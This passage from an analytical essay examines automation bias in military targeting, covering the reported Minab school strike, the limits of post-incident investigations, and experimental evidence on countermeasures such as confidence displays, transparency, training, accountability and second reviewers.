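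"Overreliance on AI" could mean several things. Maven might have recommended the school as a target, and people might have accepted the recommendation without checking. It might only have displayed the old record in a modern program, making the record look more current than it was. Or it might have produced targets so quickly that reviewers had no time to examine each one. The first two possibilities would involve automation bias if reviewers neglected other available evidence. The third could happen even if every reviewer distrusted the software. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review".

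| Claim about Minab | State of the evidence by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Strong physical evidence and a reported preliminary finding, but no direct official acceptance of responsibility |
| Planners used outdated data | Several news organisations reported this, citing officials |
| Officials ignored warnings in the software | Reported by CNN, citing three unnamed sources |
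| Overreliance on AI contributed | Reportedly a finding of the unpublished inquiry, but other sources blame people |
| The attack was a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe so, and the US rejects its report |

Gulf News reports that the UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This is consistent with the account of outdated data, because planners could have chosen that building while being wrong about what it was. According to Crust News, however, the mission thought that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".

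Outsiders have had little opportunity to test these explanations. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT alleged that the military had not ordered a standard review in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a strike. That review is separate from the investigation and would normally have begun almost immediately.

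### Knowing how it ended

Investigators know how the event ended, which the people they study did not know when they acted. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. A viewer who knows that children died in Kabul will search the video for a child and may find one quickly. The analysts had to notice the same figure while watching for a bomb, other vehicles and possible accomplices.

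Warning investigators about hindsight bias is unlikely to remove it. A better test would be to show the footage to other trained analysts who do not know the case, mixed with footage of real attackers and harmless drivers. If most of them noticed the child, the original team probably should have noticed too. If hardly any did, the image quality or the time available would be more to blame. Investigators could also give half the new analysts the original intelligence about a white Corolla, to measure how much it affected what they saw.

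Recordings help investigators because hindsight cannot change them. The Vincennes investigators could compare what the crew remembered with the altitudes Aegis had recorded. In Uruzgan, the crew's doubts about the children were on tape. Minab may be harder to reconstruct if the crucial error was someone's failure, years earlier, to update a database, because an analyst who never thought to check the building would have recorded nothing about it.

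Selection creates a different problem, because investigators see many decisions that went wrong and few that went right. Suppose two units each make 1,000 decisions, including 20 mistakes, and in both units people dismissed a contrary sign before 18 of the 20 mistakes.

| | Mistakes | Correct decisions | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, contrary sign dismissed | 18 | 282 | 6% |
| Unit A, no sign dismissed | 2 | 698 | 0.3% |
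| Unit B, contrary sign dismissed | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| Unit B, no sign dismissed | 2 | 98 | 2% |

An investigator who studied only the mistakes would find the same pattern in both units and might blame confirmation bias in both. In Unit A, the risk of a mistake is about 20 times as high when people dismiss contrary signs. In Unit B, the risk is the same either way, because people dismiss such signs just as often when they are right. An investigator could tell the two units apart only by also examining correct decisions, which usually nobody does.

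The selection is also one-sided because in all five cases people attacked when they should have waited. Waiting can also be a mistake. After the attack on the Stark, investigators faulted officers for doing too little to defend the ship. Cases of only one kind can't show how often a crew should fire, because mistaken attacks make it look dangerous to trust a threat warning and failures to defend a ship make it look dangerous to doubt one.

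Some mistaken strikes are also never investigated. In Kabul, journalists could visit the house and speak to the family within days. A similar strike in a remote village might remain on record as a success. If the mistakes that are discovered are mostly those with many victims or surviving witnesses, investigations will give a distorted picture of both how often mistakes happen and how they usually happen.

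### When "bias" hides other faults

Attributing a mistake to bias directs attention to the person who made the final judgment. One way to test the attribution is to ask what an unbiased person would have done in the same position. In the Tornado case, an unbiased operator would still have seen a track labelled as a missile, received no reply to the identification request and had about a minute to act. That operator might well have fired. Better identification equipment or a working link to headquarters would probably have done more good than an unbiased operator.

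A more careful missile crew would probably have changed nothing at Minab, because it would have received the same target. Schwartz, in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, cites an NPR report that Central Command had only one person assigned to limiting civilian casualties when the war began, after cuts in staff and budget. One person can't examine thousands of targets, however open-minded they are. If the reports about unconnected systems are also true, a reviewer could have searched one database conscientiously and still missed the analyst's note in another.

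An unbiased observer would have had a better chance of catching the mistake in Uruzgan or Kabul, where the contrary evidence was in the video. Even there, organisations influenced what people believed by telling observers what kind of car to look for and deciding which messages should reach the commander. A crew's bias is most dangerous when nobody else sees the original evidence or feels able to challenge the crew's account of it.

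The same problem affects the common proposal to have a person approve strikes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Humans made the decisions in all five cases, but they lacked correct information, the time to look for it, or the willingness to take it seriously. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

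A finding of bias can also affect who gets the blame, because it suggests an honest mistake, which is easier to forgive than recklessness. The Navy's investigators decided that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently on the information that reached the bridge team. The inspector general's review of the Kabul strike found confirmation bias but no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Those conclusions may be right, but the armed forces were investigating their own people and had an interest in explanations that did not implicate senior commanders or expensive systems. Outside investigators are more independent, though they usually can't see classified records.

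Armed forces could reduce several of these problems by investigating a random sample of strikes, including apparently successful ones. Suppose investigators examined 100 strikes and found that crews had dismissed contrary evidence in 40. Five of those 40 had hit the wrong people, compared with one of the other 60. With only six mistakes, this would give a rough estimate of how much dismissing contrary evidence raises the risk. Commanders could not get such an estimate from investigations of known disasters alone, because those exclude crews who dismissed contrary evidence and turned out to be right.

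## Trials of countermeasures

A countermeasure that stops people from accepting wrong advice can easily make them reject correct advice too. Many trials measure only one of these errors, but a fair trial has to measure both, along with the time and effort the countermeasure takes.

### Showing how confident the computer is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 75 per cent of the time cannot tell which recommendations to doubt. A confidence display estimates how likely each recommendation is to be right, so the operator can check just the doubtful ones.

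McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a decision aid with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. The aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft during 28 approaches. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, which suggests that the display helped them abandon a mistaken diagnosis.

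A drawback of the display was that many pilots, by their own account, rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. That rule suited this experiment unusually well, because low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for high-confidence advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested less extreme confidence labels. In their study, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had to compare travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, allow for conditions such as rain, and give each factor the weight shown on screen. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident", which meant it was right 90 per cent of the time, or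 "somewhat confident", which meant 60 per cent.

The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, although the students did use them. They accepted more of the highly confident advice and less of the somewhat confident advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A simple calculation explains the difference between the two experiments. Suppose that an aid gives half of its recommendations with high confidence and half with low, and that each case has only two possible answers. The table shows how many correct decisions an operator would make in 100 cases using only the aid.

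| Accuracy of the advice | Follow all of it | Reject the low-confidence half |
|---|---|---|
| 89% when confident, 25% when not (as in the icing study) | 57 | 82 |
| 90% when confident, 60% when not (as in the vehicle study) | 75 | 65 |

Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is better than a guess, so an operator who rejects it automatically will do worse. A low-confidence label should prompt a check, and its value then depends on whether the operator is short of time. In the vehicle study, 25 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, including 20 of the 50 with lower confidence. An operator who had time to check only half the recommendations, and caught every mistake in that half, would leave 12 or 13 mistakes uncorrected by choosing at random but only five by checking the low-confidence half.

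The students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and no other task, so they needed this help less than an operator with four drones does. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that people doing a second task in earlier studies benefited from graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" and "too high". Bartlett and McCarley, by contrast, found no benefit when people judged whether a picture had more blue or orange dots. The result was the same whether the aid gave its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1.

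Confidence displays are also limited by the information the software has, which better training cannot fix. If the software has no record of yesterday's photograph of a drilling rig, it may label the vehicle on the farm a launcher with 95 per cent confidence, and the operator will be least likely to check the label when a check would help.

### Showing the computer's reasons

Transparency is the extent to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and with what confidence. Many experiments use a three-layer scheme by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. The first layer shows the automation's goals, the second adds the reasons for its advice, and the third adds the predicted result of following that advice.

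*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary of the results, participants used the agent's advice more accurately and trusted the agent more when they saw more of its reasoning, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

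The 2024 vehicle experiment shows the source of such a gain in more detail. Every student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a transparent one. The transparent display marked which vehicle the aid rated higher on each measure. It also showed the aid's calculations as bar graphs, with a symbol above each bar for any condition, such as rain, that the aid had included. If the aid had not included rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

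With the transparent display, students accepted more of the right advice, a moderate effect of 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, and rated their workload slightly lower. Students without confidence labels also made correct decisions faster, but the difference in speed was not significant for those with labels. Students did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display gave them everything they needed to spot the aid's mistakes.

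Transparency therefore reduced algorithm aversion but left automation bias roughly unchanged. Earlier experiments in the same laboratory had similar results. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, studied a similar vehicle task under time pressure. Transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but again mostly by making them more willing to accept right advice. It did not reduce their workload.

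A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues had a worse result. People managing several unmanned vehicles with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and became less able to tell it from correct advice. The invented figures below show how the two patterns would affect an operator who receives 75 correct and 25 wrong recommendations.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
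|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Transparent, if people reject as much wrong advice as before | 66 | 15 | 81 |
| Transparent, if people reject less of it | 63 | 11 | 74 |

The last row would be more worrying if accepting wrong advice could kill someone and rejecting right advice only wasted fuel. A designer who tested the display only for overall accuracy would see one fewer correct decision in 100 and might miss that operators accepted wrong advice four more times.

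One possible reason for these results is that people read an explanation as a justification. A graph with neat bars and a green border around the winner looks like careful analysis. To find the mistake, a student had to notice that the graph omitted something, then check the map to confirm that it belonged there. A display that listed what the aid had left out ("not used: rain on route 2") would make the omission visible, if the software could identify it. For the farm, the most useful line might be "not used: image from yesterday".

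The effect of transparency also depends on how reliable people believe the aid to be. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, perhaps because they saw little reason to study the graphs. If so, transparency will help less with the highly reliable aids that armed forces want to buy.

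In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting operators choose how much detail they saw did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did.

The students in the 2024 experiment averaged 20 years old, and after every mission they learned whether the aid had been right. Drone operators seldom get such feedback, so they may take much longer to learn when an explanation is misleading. However, studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear control rooms and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency helps. Experts in those jobs often watch automation act and step in when necessary, whereas the students answered "yes" or "no" to 200 separate recommendations.

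### Showing the evidence on both sides

The Navy's TADMUS project designed its prototype display to help officers examine their own judgments, whereas the displays described so far explain the computer's conclusions. One part of the TADMUS screen showed the evidence for and against a hypothesis about an aircraft, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to keep believing it.

The list of assumptions could counter the habit of explaining away contrary facts one at a time. An officer who believes that an aircraft is hostile may explain its climb as a trick, its civilian code as a disguise and its position in an airline corridor as cover. Each explanation is plausible, but an officer who sees all three in a list may realise how much that belief depends on guesses.

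The prototype also plotted each aircraft's history. The display on the Vincennes had no such plot, so officers had to work out changes in altitude in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator, according to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. With a plot, they could see at a glance from an upward-sloping line that an aircraft was climbing. This gives officers one less opportunity to fill in a number they cannot remember with one they expect, though it does not correct their reasoning.

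In Navy trials, experienced command teams kept better track of the most important aircraft and ships when they had the prototype. But the trials compared the whole set of displays with the Navy's existing equipment, so they cannot show how much the table of evidence contributed. The aircraft histories alone might have produced most of the benefit.

Narrower experiments give some support for showing contrary evidence. These include Chuanromanee and Metoyer's online study with red dots and the MITRE test of a structured method, where the support came from participants who had never worked as analysts.

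A table of evidence can also mislead, because readers tend to count the items. Suppose three items are each 1.1 times as likely to appear if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is harmless, and a fourth is four times as likely to appear if it is harmless. An operator who starts at even odds should then put the probability of a launcher at 25 per cent, even though three of the four items favour it. Displaying the strength of each item would help, but for most battlefield reports nobody has the data to estimate it.

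### Warning people about the bias

Training is cheaper than a new display, and armed forces already have a system for delivering it. In the simplest version, instructors tell people about a bias and ask them to watch for it.

Skitka's flight-simulator study, which compared pairs of students with students working alone, also tested different ways of briefing them about the automated aid. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. One group was told that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third was told to check and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

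| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Told about the two errors and that they must check | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who heard about the errors followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either other group. Neither the order to check by itself nor adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had a significant effect. A prompt that appears every time carries no information about when to be careful, so people may soon stop reading it.

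Even after the best training, students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The training also had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole study. This difference makes sense because a student who remembers the warning can be suspicious of a wrong instruction, but a missing alert gives no cue for suspicion. To avoid omission errors, students had to keep watching the gauges for the whole session, which is just as tiring for someone who knows why people stop watching.

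Skitka measured only the two kinds of error on the 12 faulty events, so the results do not show whether the warned students also rejected more correct instructions. *Training for Rapid Interpretation of Voluminous Multimodal Data* (Blunt, Stanley and Folds, 2008), a study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggests that this is a real risk. In its four experiments, student volunteers looked for incidents in a large amount of information in several formats. The researchers designed the tasks to induce seven common errors of judgment, and the volunteers made all seven.

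Researchers then tried to teach people to recognise the situations in which these errors were likely. Individuals who received this training did no better than a control group, but a general warning that there were traps reduced false alarms. Teams that received training reported the fewest false alarms but also the fewest real incidents, and the researchers could not tell whether the training or the warning was responsible.

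People who become more cautious without getting better at telling real incidents from harmless ones would be expected to raise fewer alarms, both true and false. Whether that is an improvement depends on the job. A drone operator about to recommend a strike should probably be more cautious, but one scanning a road for bombs ahead of a convoy may do more harm by staying silent than by raising a false alarm.

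### Letting people see the computer fail

People can also learn about a system's limits by watching it make mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid fail, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but still did not check everything they should have.

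Manzey's later experiment, in which one early failure made people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, supports the same approach. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn and colleagues' study of West Point cadets, also supports it. The review found that people made more automation bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly very high than with aids whose accuracy varied.

These results are better evidence for practice than for instruction, because seeing the aid fail seems to change people's behaviour in a way that hearing about a failure does not. Nearly everyone in these experiments had heard that the aid could be wrong, including the students in Skitka's simulator who followed most of its wrong instructions.

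The failure rate used in training matters, however. Suppose an aid fails once in 200 recommendations in real use, and checking its advice is worthwhile only if it fails more than once in 100. A trainer who makes it fail once in ten, so that trainees see enough examples, will teach them to check far too often. Telling trainees the real rate might help, but what they experience in training may influence them more. The experiments also lasted only hours, so they cannot show whether one vivid failure in training still affects an operator after a year of correct advice.

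### Teaching people to question their own story

Marvin Cohen, who had argued that laboratory researchers exaggerate bias, also developed training for naval officers. Cohen and colleagues did not ask officers to abandon their intuition or calculate probabilities. They taught them to take their first assessment and look for its weak points:

1. Build a story that explains what the aircraft has done and predicts what it will do next.
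2. Look for facts that conflict with the story, and try to explain them.
3. Examine the explanations, and ask whether the story now rests on too many doubtful assumptions.
4. Make a plan in case the story is wrong.

In one exercise, officers imagine that an infallible crystal ball has told them their assessment is false, and they have to explain how that could be. When they find an explanation, the crystal ball rejects that one too. This makes officers produce alternatives they might not have thought of while defending their view. The idea is similar to Klayman and Ha's point that people find it easier to test a specific alternative than to attack their own hypothesis.

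Officers also learned to question a story only if they had time, the stakes were high and the situation was unusual. Without this limit, the training could slow down officers who were quick and usually correct.

Cohen and colleagues reported that trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and considered more alternative assessments. These habits are useful, but the course taught them, so an officer could display them without becoming more accurate. An officer who is right about nine aircraft in ten and learns to find an alternative explanation for all of them may abandon some correct judgments. To settle whether the training improves accuracy, researchers would need to score trained and untrained officers on many aircraft whose identity is known, including airliners that behave normally.

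### What governments have asked for

Governments have relied heavily on training. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is non-binding, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote a provision that asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they make sound judgments in context and the risk of automation bias is reduced. In May 2025, the draft text of a United Nations group on autonomous weapons also called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible.

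The trials only partly support the Declaration's approach. Operators need to understand a system's limits, since someone who thinks an aid is infallible has no reason to check it. But Skitka's students knew their aid was fallible and still followed many of its wrong instructions. Warning them about the bias helped more, and experience of failures may help more still. An annual lecture on how the software works could satisfy the Declaration's wording, but it is probably the least effective of these options.

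The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but this may be because they were better at identifying aircraft. If so, the best training against automation bias may be more practice at identifying aircraft unaided.

The provision is also one-sided, because it covers automation bias but not the rejection of good advice. Training that made operators distrust every recommendation would reduce automation bias but could still increase the number of mistaken strikes. It would be better to require states to measure both errors before and after training.

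### Holding someone answerable

People who expect to explain a decision may examine the evidence more carefully. Cummings cites a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock in which accountability reduced the primacy effect, though the participants were judging other people without help from a computer.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students in a flight simulator that they would have to justify their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability is one of the few remedies that reduced both. The result also fits an earlier finding of Skitka's that commission errors correlated strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility.

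In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots and found the effect harder to produce in professionals. Pilots know that they could lose their licence or their lives if they make a mistake, so an experimenter's announcement may add very little. The same may be true of drone crews, who work under military law and often on recorded channels.

The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. An operator who has to answer only for speed has a reason to skip checks. One who faces an inquiry after every mistaken strike, but never after failing to stop an attack, has a reason to reject correct warnings. If an organisation punishes people for overriding the computer but not for following it, accountability will strengthen automation bias.

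Cummings warns that an interface can weaken people's sense of responsibility by creating a "moral buffer", her term for a psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. A computer can create this distance by making a remote killing look like a video game, or by appearing to be a legitimate authority that has already made the decision. Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. About 35 per cent refused to continue when the victim was in another room, compared with 70 per cent when the victim was in sight.

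The comparison with weapons is suggestive, but Milgram's participants were obeying a person. Distance also varies between unmanned systems. The controller of a cruise missile may never see anyone near the target, whereas the drone crew in Uruzgan watched the travellers for hours and still misjudged who they were. A stronger feeling of responsibility might have made the crew take the reports of children more seriously, or more anxious to protect the soldiers they believed were in danger.

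### Adding a second person

Adding a second observer seems likely to reduce the number of missed problems. If each observer misses 30 per cent of problems, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 9 per cent.

Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. In a related NASA simulation, two-person crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias, though there were no solo pilots for comparison. One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the work. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen when working in groups of three as they did alone. If sharing the job raises each person's chance of missing a problem from 30 to 55 per cent, the pair will together miss about 30 per cent of problems, about as many as one person working alone.

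The two people may also not act independently, because they see the same recommendation. A colleague who sees the label "probable launcher" before the picture can make the same mistake as the operator. The Georgia Tech teams made far fewer false alarms than individuals, but they also detected fewer real incidents, as might happen if a team reports something only when its members agree.

Contrary to the usual conclusion, Cummings suggests designing systems so that as few people as possible take part in a decision, to keep responsibility from spreading. She adds that people may also shift responsibility to the computer, as if it were another member of the group. Her recommendation goes further than the evidence, because Skitka's second student had other work to do. A colleague who only checked, and who had to record an opinion before seeing the computer's, might do much better. That arrangement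 would require a second salary and add some delay, so a commander might reserve it for strikes and leave routine retasking to one person.

### Correcting reasoning or supporting expertise

These remedies reflect the disagreement between researchers who study bias in laboratories and those who study experts at work. Warnings, orders to check and structured methods are meant to correct faulty reasoning, while better information and more practice are meant to help skilled operators who are poorly served by their equipment.

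Attempts to correct people's behaviour directly have had mixed results. Orders and prompts to check had no measurable effect, specialised training in spotting errors failed in the Georgia Tech experiments, and a warning about automation bias helped with only one kind of error. Supporting people with better information has worked somewhat better, since most trials of transparency and some trials of confidence displays found that people made better use of an aid. However, the information often made people more willing to agree with the computer without helping them catch its mistakes.

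The contrast between working with experts' reasoning and correcting it is less sharp in practice than in theory. Cohen's training starts from the officer's own story and then corrects it. The TADMUS screen presented information in a form that suited experts and also showed them the evidence against their view. In their brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues treat the user, the technical design and the organisation as separate sources of the problem, which suggests that a remedy aimed at only one of them will often be insufficient.

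The choice of countermeasure should also depend on whether an operator's intuition can be trusted for the task. An experienced operator mainly needs a clear picture and enough viewing time to recognise a common vehicle. When the operator has to judge whether a building is free of civilians, however, intuition may be only a guess. A rule that requires a second look or an independent opinion is then safer than a display that supports intuition, even if the rule sometimes delays a correct decision.

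Feedback would help under either view, because it exposes the software's mistakes as well as the operator's. The students in the 2024 vehicle experiment received it after every mission, but armed forces would have to use drone flights and analysts' time to provide it.
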